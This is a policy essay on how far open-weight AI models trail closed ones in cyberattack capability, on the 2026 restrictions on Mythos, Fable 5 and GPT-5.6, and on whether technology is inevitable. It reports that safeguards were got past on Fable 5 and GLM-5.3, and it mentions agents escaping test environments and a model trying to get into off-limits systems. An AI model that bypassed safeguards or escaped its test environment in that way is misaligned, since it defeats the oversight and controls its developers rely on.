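The most detailed comparison for cyberattack is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute gave the models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

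AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking even when new. AISI therefore estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from a range of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives the network exercises less weight because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a particular hacking skill or is bad at sustaining a long plan.

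The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that GLM-5.2, a June model, was similar on cyber tasks to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. But across all capabilities, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so the general gap is about two months longer than the cyber gap.

Epoch found the opposite pattern. The general gap it measured averaged four months between January and late May 2026. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored on cyber where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. The two organisations used different tests and models, so both may be right, but it would be unwise to assume that hacking ability spreads either faster or more slowly than other capabilities.

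Epoch's four-month average also depends on a lenient definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. To allow for noise, it recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. Noisier results make this test easier to pass and the gap look shorter. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months.

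The gap may not be closing in general. Epoch previously estimated it at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so its estimate of the general gap grew slightly while AISI's estimate of the cyber gap was shrinking.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent figures, from December. It measures how many days each major open model's weights came out after the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. It was only 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November.

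An open model's lag is smallest on release day, however. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model coming out. If a capability is just beyond one open model, it stays out of reach until the next good one comes out. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 100 days after K3's. If no other open model overtook K3 in between, a closed model that was released just after the one K3 matched, and was only slightly better, would have gone unmatched for about 195 days.

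Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, thinks they are in a state of "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he argues that their long-run trajectory depends more on economics than on ability. If so, benchmark trends alone are a poor basis for predicting the gap between open and closed models. The gap could widen if closed models earn most of the revenue and their developers spend it on better ones, or close if a government or company pays to develop frontier models and gives them away.

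### Why test scores and real use come apart

Developers can train a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail closed ones by roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, but by 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Epoch thinks the likely reason is that open-model developers optimise harder for public benchmarks. Clark suspects the same of Moonshot's K3, which matched or came close to the best closed models on the usual tests but seemed brittle. Clark's company competes with Moonshot, but the difference between public and secret benchmarks doesn't depend on his impression.

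Tests can also be too easy to show which model is ahead. Epoch AI looked back at the first comparisons of Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that scores on many of the benchmarks were close to the maximum. Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but this became clear only with harder tests. An open model can therefore seem to have caught up with a withheld one just because both score near the maximum.

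Even an accurate ranking can mislead when new models appear every few weeks. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that in October another index from Artificial Analysis placed K3.1 Pro second only to Anthropic's Opus 5.5. A model in second place can still be two months behind, so this ranking doesn't mean that open models had practically caught up.

These problems mostly make open models look closer than they are. But the practical gap may be smaller than the measured one for attackers, because they only need a model that is good enough, and they can try again when it fails. A model that completes an attack in one attempt out of ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Retrying is also cheap. AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2, against about $85 with the closed models it matched.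 However, AISI's simulation leaves out defenders, who may notice the first failure on a real network.

There is also some evidence from real software. Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published these fixes but not yet shipped them to users. The fixes showed the model where to look, so it did not have to discover the flaws itself, but that does not make users of an unpatched browser any safer.

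### Mythos Preview and Kimi K3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to vetted organisations. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. On one reading, the restriction kept this level of capability out of wider reach for 100 days, counting to K3's announcement, or 111 days, counting to the release of its weights.

That is right only if K3 was comparable to Mythos Preview. The British and American institutes tested K3 together, and the table combines figures from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the tests, so the table compares what the models can do, whether or not their developers allow it.

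| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Exploits that ran the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average progress in the 32-step network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The second row matters most. An exploit that runs the attacker's own code can take over the target, and Anthropic had found Mythos Preview much better at writing such exploits than any earlier model. This ability had made Mythos Preview worrying. K3 did not write such an exploit, though it could still do harm, since it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. On this second reading, 111 days is a lower bound, because K3 still lacked the ability when its weights came out.

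The next candidate was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks of testing with vetted security partners and then published them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The weights came out about 143 days after Mythos Preview. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

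Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor of Z.ai, show that GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview, but not that it does it as well. Barry's estimate doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on the date one counts back from. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release is late January to late February, well before Mythos Preview. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the same result by comparing "today's" best open model with closed models from six to seven months ago. Counting back from their late-October date gives the weeks around Mythos Preview's announcement.

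If GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos Preview, withholding kept that level of capability out of reach for a little under five months. If it isn't, and a gap of six to seven months applies to Mythos Preview as well, a comparable open model would have been due between early October and early November. Five to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate, and the popular figure of three months is probably too low.

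The comparison so far is with publishing the weights on 7 April, which Anthropic was presumably never going to do. A more realistic alternative was to sell a version with guardrails straight away, as it later did with Fable 5 on 9 June. Rivals could then have started collecting outputs 63 days sooner, so compared with this alternative, the restriction delayed a distilled model by at most 63 days. The restriction could have gained more time if guardrails built in a hurry in April had turned out to be weak.

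### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

The reliability of the two-month figure depends on how heavily Chinese developers rely on distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of improving K3 by training it on Fable's best outputs. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which fall under US export controls.

The Decoder thinks K3's weak cyber results fit the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set built from Claude's answers would contain plenty of general programming but very little on exploits. A model trained on it would do well on ordinary benchmarks and badly on exploit tests, as K3 did. But K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had trained it independently and put little effort into hacking. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks, and the model improved, so a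 filter on Claude's outputs cannot keep a determined rival from developing the ability on its own.

Several analysts doubted that distillation explained most of K3's ability. They credited much of it to the model's size (2.8 trillion parameters, the largest open model at the time) and to Moonshot's skill in the later stages of training. Even some who were sure that Moonshot had copied from Claude thought copying explained only part of K3's ability. The dates support these doubts in Fable's case. Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 went on sale, and Anthropic had suspended Fable for about three weeks that summer. That may have been long enough to add a round of training on Fable's answers, but it is very little time to build a model of that size around them. Moonshot could have collected answers from older Claude models over a longer period, but Kratsios did not allege that.

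The accusation, if true, weakens the administration's own case against slowing down. If Chinese models depend on American outputs and American chips, American companies can slow their Chinese rivals by withholding both, and Bessent's remark that the Chinese won't pause is a weaker reason to carry on. If the doubters are right, a guarded release helps copiers less, so a developer has less reason to withhold a model just to prevent copying. Moonshot would then also be stronger evidence for replaceability, because it could have developed most of its model's capability without help.

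### A few firms and a great many chips

Critics of inevitability such as the software engineer Fernando Borretti stress that only a few firms build the leading models, using chips and data centres that hardly anyone else can afford. Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models. According to Mantell and Stewart, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top spot on Epoch's index in October.

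The chip supply chain is narrower still. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines TSMC needs. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they are difficult to hide. A government would therefore have a fairly short list to check to find out who could train the next frontier model.

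This is good evidence against the idea that frontier AI simply emerges from widespread know-how. If the few companies able to reach a new capability first all waited, perhaps because a rule required it, there would be no stronger model for anyone to distil or steal. Followers would have to train their own models independently, with less money and fewer chips. The capability would arrive later, but we couldn't infer how much later from the measured gap between closed and open models.

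Having only a few leading companies offers less protection once one of them has demonstrated a capability. If Epoch's estimates are right, Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5's score with only a fraction of the computation. Interconnects also describes the open-weight market as having far more developers than the closed one. An agreement among four companies might therefore delay a new capability, but keeping an existing one out of open-weight models would require many more developers to cooperate, several of them in China.

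Running a large open model also takes a lot of hardware. At half a byte per parameter, K3's weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of about 44 high-end consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Most people who want to use it have to rent servers, and the rental companies can at least check who their customers are. But this obstacle is temporary as well. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A criminal group with money for servers can use a capability as soon as someone publishes the weights, while an amateur with one graphics card may have to wait several months.

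## Models held back or withdrawn in 2026

Developers and the US government held back or withdrew powerful models, or parts of them, at least six times between April and November 2026. These cases show that releases are not "unstoppable" in the strictest sense, because someone can prevent one at least for a while. People who use the word usually mean that nobody can prevent a release for long enough to matter, and the cases are weaker evidence against that claim.

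| Model | Who held it back | What they withheld | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, by choice | Access for everyone except chosen partners | From 7 April; a guarded model of the same class went on sale on 9 June |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department, under export-control law | In effect, all access | 12 June to 1 July; some Mythos 5 users regained access on 26 June |
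| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Access for everyone except about 20 companies at first | 26 June to 9 July |
| OpenAI's models in development | OpenAI, by choice | Some training and research | Two weeks in the summer; until 28 August for the largest training run |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, by choice | Training material on cyberattacks | Released without it on 23 October |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba, by choice | The weights | Since mid-November |

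### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative. Willison (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company thought the model was so good at finding security flaws that the whole software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic invited a group of organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, to use it for defence.

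Anthropic did not expect the capability to stay scarce for long. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told WIRED in April that people should prepare for a world where such capabilities are broadly available "in 6, 12, 24 months", a remark WIRED later quoted in *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*. Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but its eventual goal, quoted in WaveSpeedAI's *What is Claude Mythos Preview*, was to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale".

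In June, after 63 days of restricted access, Anthropic released a Mythos-level model, Fable 5, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5's filters pass certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. The release only partly ended the restriction, because the public got most of the model's abilities but not the most dangerous ones.

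The restriction gave the partners a head start on repairs, such as Mozilla's fixes to Firefox. The value of that head start was limited because somebody still has to fix each flaw found. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) points out that the people who patch software often couldn't keep up with the reports they already had. Most defenders were not partners and got no head start. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales, and in the month before launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards, taking staff from other teams.

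### The June directive

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut off access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

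An agency normally publishes a draft of a new rule and invites comments. Lawfare explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can avoid this delay by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence for a particular export. Under the same regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the bureau relied on a 2018 law that lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

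The directive's legal basis was open to question. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found no precedent for a licence requirement on these grounds that applied to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. An essay in the Harvard Law Review raises the more basic question of whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt to a model and gets a reply, since the weights stay on American servers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

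The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, they had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the test is a good one, because if a much weaker model can do the same thing, the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have.

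The security professionals who protested had made much the same point. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos added that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Not all the signatories rejected regulation. In *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, they asked that any rules rest on scientific evaluation, come out of a democratic process, give companies time to fix problems and go no further than public safety requires. These demands are sensible, and they would make little sense if the government could not stop a release.

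Some critics of the letter agreed with its aim. SC Media reports that the security veteran Davi Ottenheimer opposed the directive but criticised some signatories for playing down Mythos's offensive abilities after presenting them as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security startup, thought the letter was contradictory and noted that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway.

On 26 June the government let a set of approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was back the next day, after 19 days offline. Under the terms described in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on its releases of current and future models. The Commerce Department reserved the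 right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. This safety gain is modest, given that a widely used product was unavailable for 19 days and defenders lost Mythos 5 for two of those weeks. The directive is much stronger evidence that a government can stop a release than that stopping this one was right.

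In a statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that this order met none of those conditions.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary review

The White House was gentler with OpenAI. While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

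OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It said it did not want this to become routine, arguing that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who work on cyber defence. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the model further while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

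Officially, OpenAI could have refused. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release. But OpenAI received the request within two weeks of the Commerce Department taking a competitor's best models off the market, and this very likely influenced its answer.

In an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told officials to design a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing, as the law firm Taft stresses in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. It provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it.

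Officials showed the resulting framework to selected companies on 4 August and did not plan to publish it. Axios reported that developers would store a model in a high-security environment during the 30 days, restrict employees' access to it and log everyone who used it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either.

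The voluntary framework leaves out open-weight models, any developer that declines to take part, and probably many companies with less advanced systems. Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", and another source explains that it relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill. The Daily Signal reported that officials were considering adding open-weight models. That would close an important gap for American developers, but the review would still be voluntary, so Chinese companies could ignore it.

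### OpenAI's pause

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first limited its internal work. It stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let projects resume one at a time under stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this account and adds that the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

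On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. A model reaches this level if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI had said it would eventually release Astra, and it did 27 days after the announcement. Some of that time would have gone on ordinary launch preparation.

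OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new security requirements were in place. Its new monitoring system takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the models it monitors. The company says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The effect of the pause is harder to establish. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the July break-in, Sol tried to get into off-limits systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI credits these large improvements to several long-running projects as well as recent work, so they should not all be attributed to a few weeks' delay. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the new security measures were difficult to judge while OpenAI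 had yet to publish a full technical account of the incident.

A leading developer slowed down while competing with other developers, at some expense. But it chose its own conditions for restarting and kept the pause short enough to still release the model in early September.

### Restraint at Moonshot and Alibaba

In October, Moonshot, one of the Chinese open-weight developers said to make restraint pointless, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the model would otherwise have made.

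That is a small sacrifice, and a model that scores 81% can presumably do a lot of damage. The method is still interesting because it holds up better after publication than most safeguards do. A user who strips out a model's refusals gets only what the model has already learned, so anyone who wants the missing knowledge has to find suitable material and train the model on it. This takes more skill and money than removing refusals, though a criminal group or a government may have both.

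In mid-November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it presented as a rival to the best American models, but according to Bloomberg it did not publish the weights. Its reason was probably commercial, since a company that gives away its best model has trouble charging for it. Even so, withholding the weights lets Alibaba keep control of Qwen4-Max.

If Alibaba withheld the weights for profit, its decision counts against the idea that competition always pushes developers towards the most open release. It would also mean that Alibaba could publish the weights as soon as doing so looked more profitable.

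### Legal powers in December 2026

The European Commission has the clearest power to block a release. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer could still release its model elsewhere. The Act may also not cover testing before release. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after their agents escaped from test environments, but some lawyers argue that the Act exempts such testing as research.

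The United States has no comparable statute. Its government can ask, as it did with GPT-5.6, or use export controls, as it did with Fable 5. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

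- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

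None of these is law. Under a rule like Schiff's, officials would have examined Fable 5's safeguards before anyone depended on the model, and a dispute over a bypass would have delayed the launch instead of cutting off existing customers. The rule would also have given the government a routine veto over commercial products, including the tools defenders want. The Stimson Center worries that officials could use reviews and export controls to punish companies they dislike. That worry is plausible, because the administration had clashed publicly with Anthropic over the military use of Claude before it issued the directive.

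### Why published weights are harder to reach

The June directive worked within hours because Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, anyone with a copy could have kept using the model even after Anthropic complied with the order. For this reason, export licensing has so far left out open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*.

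American law adds further obstacles. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, goes through the tools that a government might use against a free Chinese model:

- *The export regulations* generally don't cover software that its developer has published freely.
- *The Entity List* names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Putting Moonshot on it would restrict what Moonshot can buy, but an American could still download Moonshot's models.
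- *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* lets the president block dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The statute exempts informational materials, a category that includes publications and films, and courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

A court might not treat model weights the same way. A weights file consists entirely of numbers, but it is closer to a machine part than to the videos people made to communicate with each other on TikTok. The exemption also limits only what a president can do under that act. Congress can pass a different law, as it did in 2024 to force a sale of TikTok's American business.

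The government could also restrict the services around a model. Axios reports that the administration considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Stout thinks restrictions on services and transactions are the most likely to survive in court, but would rather have developers police access to their own closed models. Both approaches have limits. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A hosting rule mostly affects businesses that obey it, whereas a criminal can download the model and rent a server abroad.

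All of these difficulties begin when the weights are published. Until then, the weights are on one company's computers, and the government of the country where the company operates can intervene as easily as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. For Moonshot, that is the Chinese government, so American law is a poor guide to whether anyone could have stopped the release of Kimi K3.

### What the short restrictions are evidence of

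Each restriction was short or partial, and applied only to companies that had chosen it or were under the government's jurisdiction. Capabilities kept improving throughout. Less than three months after the directive, the public could use Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Astra, and GLM-5.3 was free to download. Schneier told WIRED in June that "it's not one model; it's the general trend of technology". He expected other models to match Mythos and Fable within months, and open models to take slightly longer.

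This pattern fits the inevitability argument, but it fits equally well with the restrictions having been intended as temporary delays. The people who imposed them on Mythos Preview, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's training also decided when to end them, mostly after getting something they wanted, such as a new safeguard, a round of tests or a set of commitments. There is no sign that any of them gave up because a rival had made the restriction useless. The fact that these restrictions were short therefore doesn't show that longer ones would have been impossible.

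Longer restrictions would be harder to sustain, however. Keeping Fable 5 offline hurt its customers more each day, while the benefit would have shrunk as other developers caught up. OpenAI could sustain a two-week pause much more easily than a two-year one. These cases show that developers and governments can stop a release for weeks or a few months when the model is closed and the developer is within a government's reach. They are weak evidence about whether anyone could keep a capability from the public for years, because nobody tried.

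Short restrictions may also affect companies they don't cover. Tarah Wheeler, chief security officer of the consulting firm TPO Group, told WIRED it was "myopic in the extreme" to think that Anthropic's competitors would not develop similar capabilities. She suggested that some probably had them already and were "holding them in reserve" while they watched how the government treated Anthropic. She was guessing, and her point was that the capability was spreading. But if she was right, the directive was also delaying releases at companies that had received no order.

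The Stimson Center objects on more practical grounds that restrictions take attention and money away from repairing vulnerable systems. It accepts that temporarily limiting Mythos may have been right, but it expects a freely available equivalent within a year and thinks the time is wasted unless defenders use it. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the country's main civilian cybersecurity agency. That cut would indeed make poor use of the time. But an export-control letter costs the government very little, and Glasswing combined a restriction with repairs, so restrictions and repairs don't have to compete. Congress could reject the cut and also give a regulator the power to delay the next model.

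## What the history of technology says about inevitability

The restrictions of 2026 did not last long enough to show whether anyone can hold back a valuable technology for decades. Older technologies offer longer tests, and people on both sides of the argument cite them.

The fullest recent case for inevitability is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate every job. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers may stand in its way, but the water still reaches the bottom. They argue that we will develop much the same technologies in much the same order whatever we choose. Their subject is AI that replaces workers, but if they are right about technology in general, nobody could keep dangerous models out of the world for good either.

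### Inventions that several people made at once

Barnett and colleagues start with simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought simultaneous discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that a discovery made only once needed special explanation.

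This is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had given up, the telephone would hardly have been delayed. But nobody was trying to stop Gray. These cases show what happens when one inventor drops out, which is roughly comparable to one AI company holding back alone. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when a government or a whole profession objects.

Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigated fields, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army, much as in Spain. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

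*Technocalvinism* takes up the same example. Drago, its author and a co-founder of the startup Workshop Labs, points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull a cart, but Drago replies that people can push carts and that the Incas had llamas, which they loaded like pack mules. The Romans made excellent concrete, and then Europeans forgot how for well over a thousand years. Drago concedes that civilisations converge "all the time" and that the wheel was more efficient, and objects only to treating convergence as a law rather than a tendency.

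That seems right, but the end of the Aztec story fits Barnett and colleagues' argument better. The Aztecs did without carts until the Spanish, who had them, conquered them. Smallpox and local allies contributed far more to the conquest than wheels did, but the Spanish still brought carts with them. A society can do without a technology for centuries if no rival has adopted it.

People disagree about how much such old cases should count. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, argues in *No True Scotland* that people are too quick to dismiss premodern societies as irrelevant. If we define a "real" civilisation as one with monumental buildings, roads and an army, then all real civilisations will have them by definition. *Are technologies inevitable*, an essay on the Progress Forum, gives more general arguments for and against inevitability. Some technologies get an early lead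 by accident and then keep it, because success attracts further investment. On the other hand, the useful technologies may be few even if the possible ones are countless, and inventors can discover the same regularities of nature by many routes. If both arguments hold, we should expect societies to converge on basic abilities, such as preserving a text, but to vary more in the products that provide them.

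### Competition and the completion conjecture

Later in their essay, Barnett and colleagues make a narrower claim, that people cannot prevent a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They don't count nuclear power, which many countries have restricted, as a counterexample because coal and gas do the same job. Their own examples are of controls that failed. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press, but Protestantism still spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad.

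Encryption is Barnett and colleagues' best example for open-weight models, because it is also software that anyone can copy. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a back door for the authorities. They write that these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. But the export rules had some effect while they lasted. For much of the decade, American companies shipped deliberately weakened encryption to foreign customers, including in web browsers, so the rules influenced which version most foreigners used and when they got a better one.

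Drago objects that the narrower claim is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people develop had decisive advantages and that any they don't develop didn't matter much. The objection is fair unless someone says in advance which technologies have decisive advantages. Barnett and colleagues name nuclear weapons, so there is at least one case on which to test their claim.

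The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a more sweeping thesis, the technological completion conjecture. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes it as the claim that humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease". Another wording on the EA Forum limits the claim to "important basic capabilities".

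The conjecture's condition can mean two things. If it refers to research in general, the conjecture implies that a ban on one line of research will fail in the end. If it refers to work on the capability in question, the conjecture is close to a truism and is compatible with a lasting ban. Neither version specifies when a technology will arrive. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) asks people who doubt that some technology will ever arrive whether they really mean never, or only not soon, and suggests they consider ten thousand years. That is a good philosophical question, but regulators have to make decisions about periods as short as the next month.

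The conjecture is also only about obtaining a capability, so it doesn't imply that whoever obtains one will distribute it. The United States, for example, tested a thermonuclear bomb in 1952 but has never sold one.

In the same essay, Bostrom observes that when a country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A world with a single decision-making authority at the top would face no outside competitors. So even for Bostrom, much of the pressure to keep developing comes from rivalry.

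In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe put economic and military competition at the centre of an account of technological determinism. He argued that competition forces societies onto similar paths, because those that decline a useful technology lose wealth, territory or influence to those that adopt it. History therefore looks more determined at larger scales. A town can keep cars out of its centre and a religious community can do without telephones, but a great power that refused railways would soon have lost its status.

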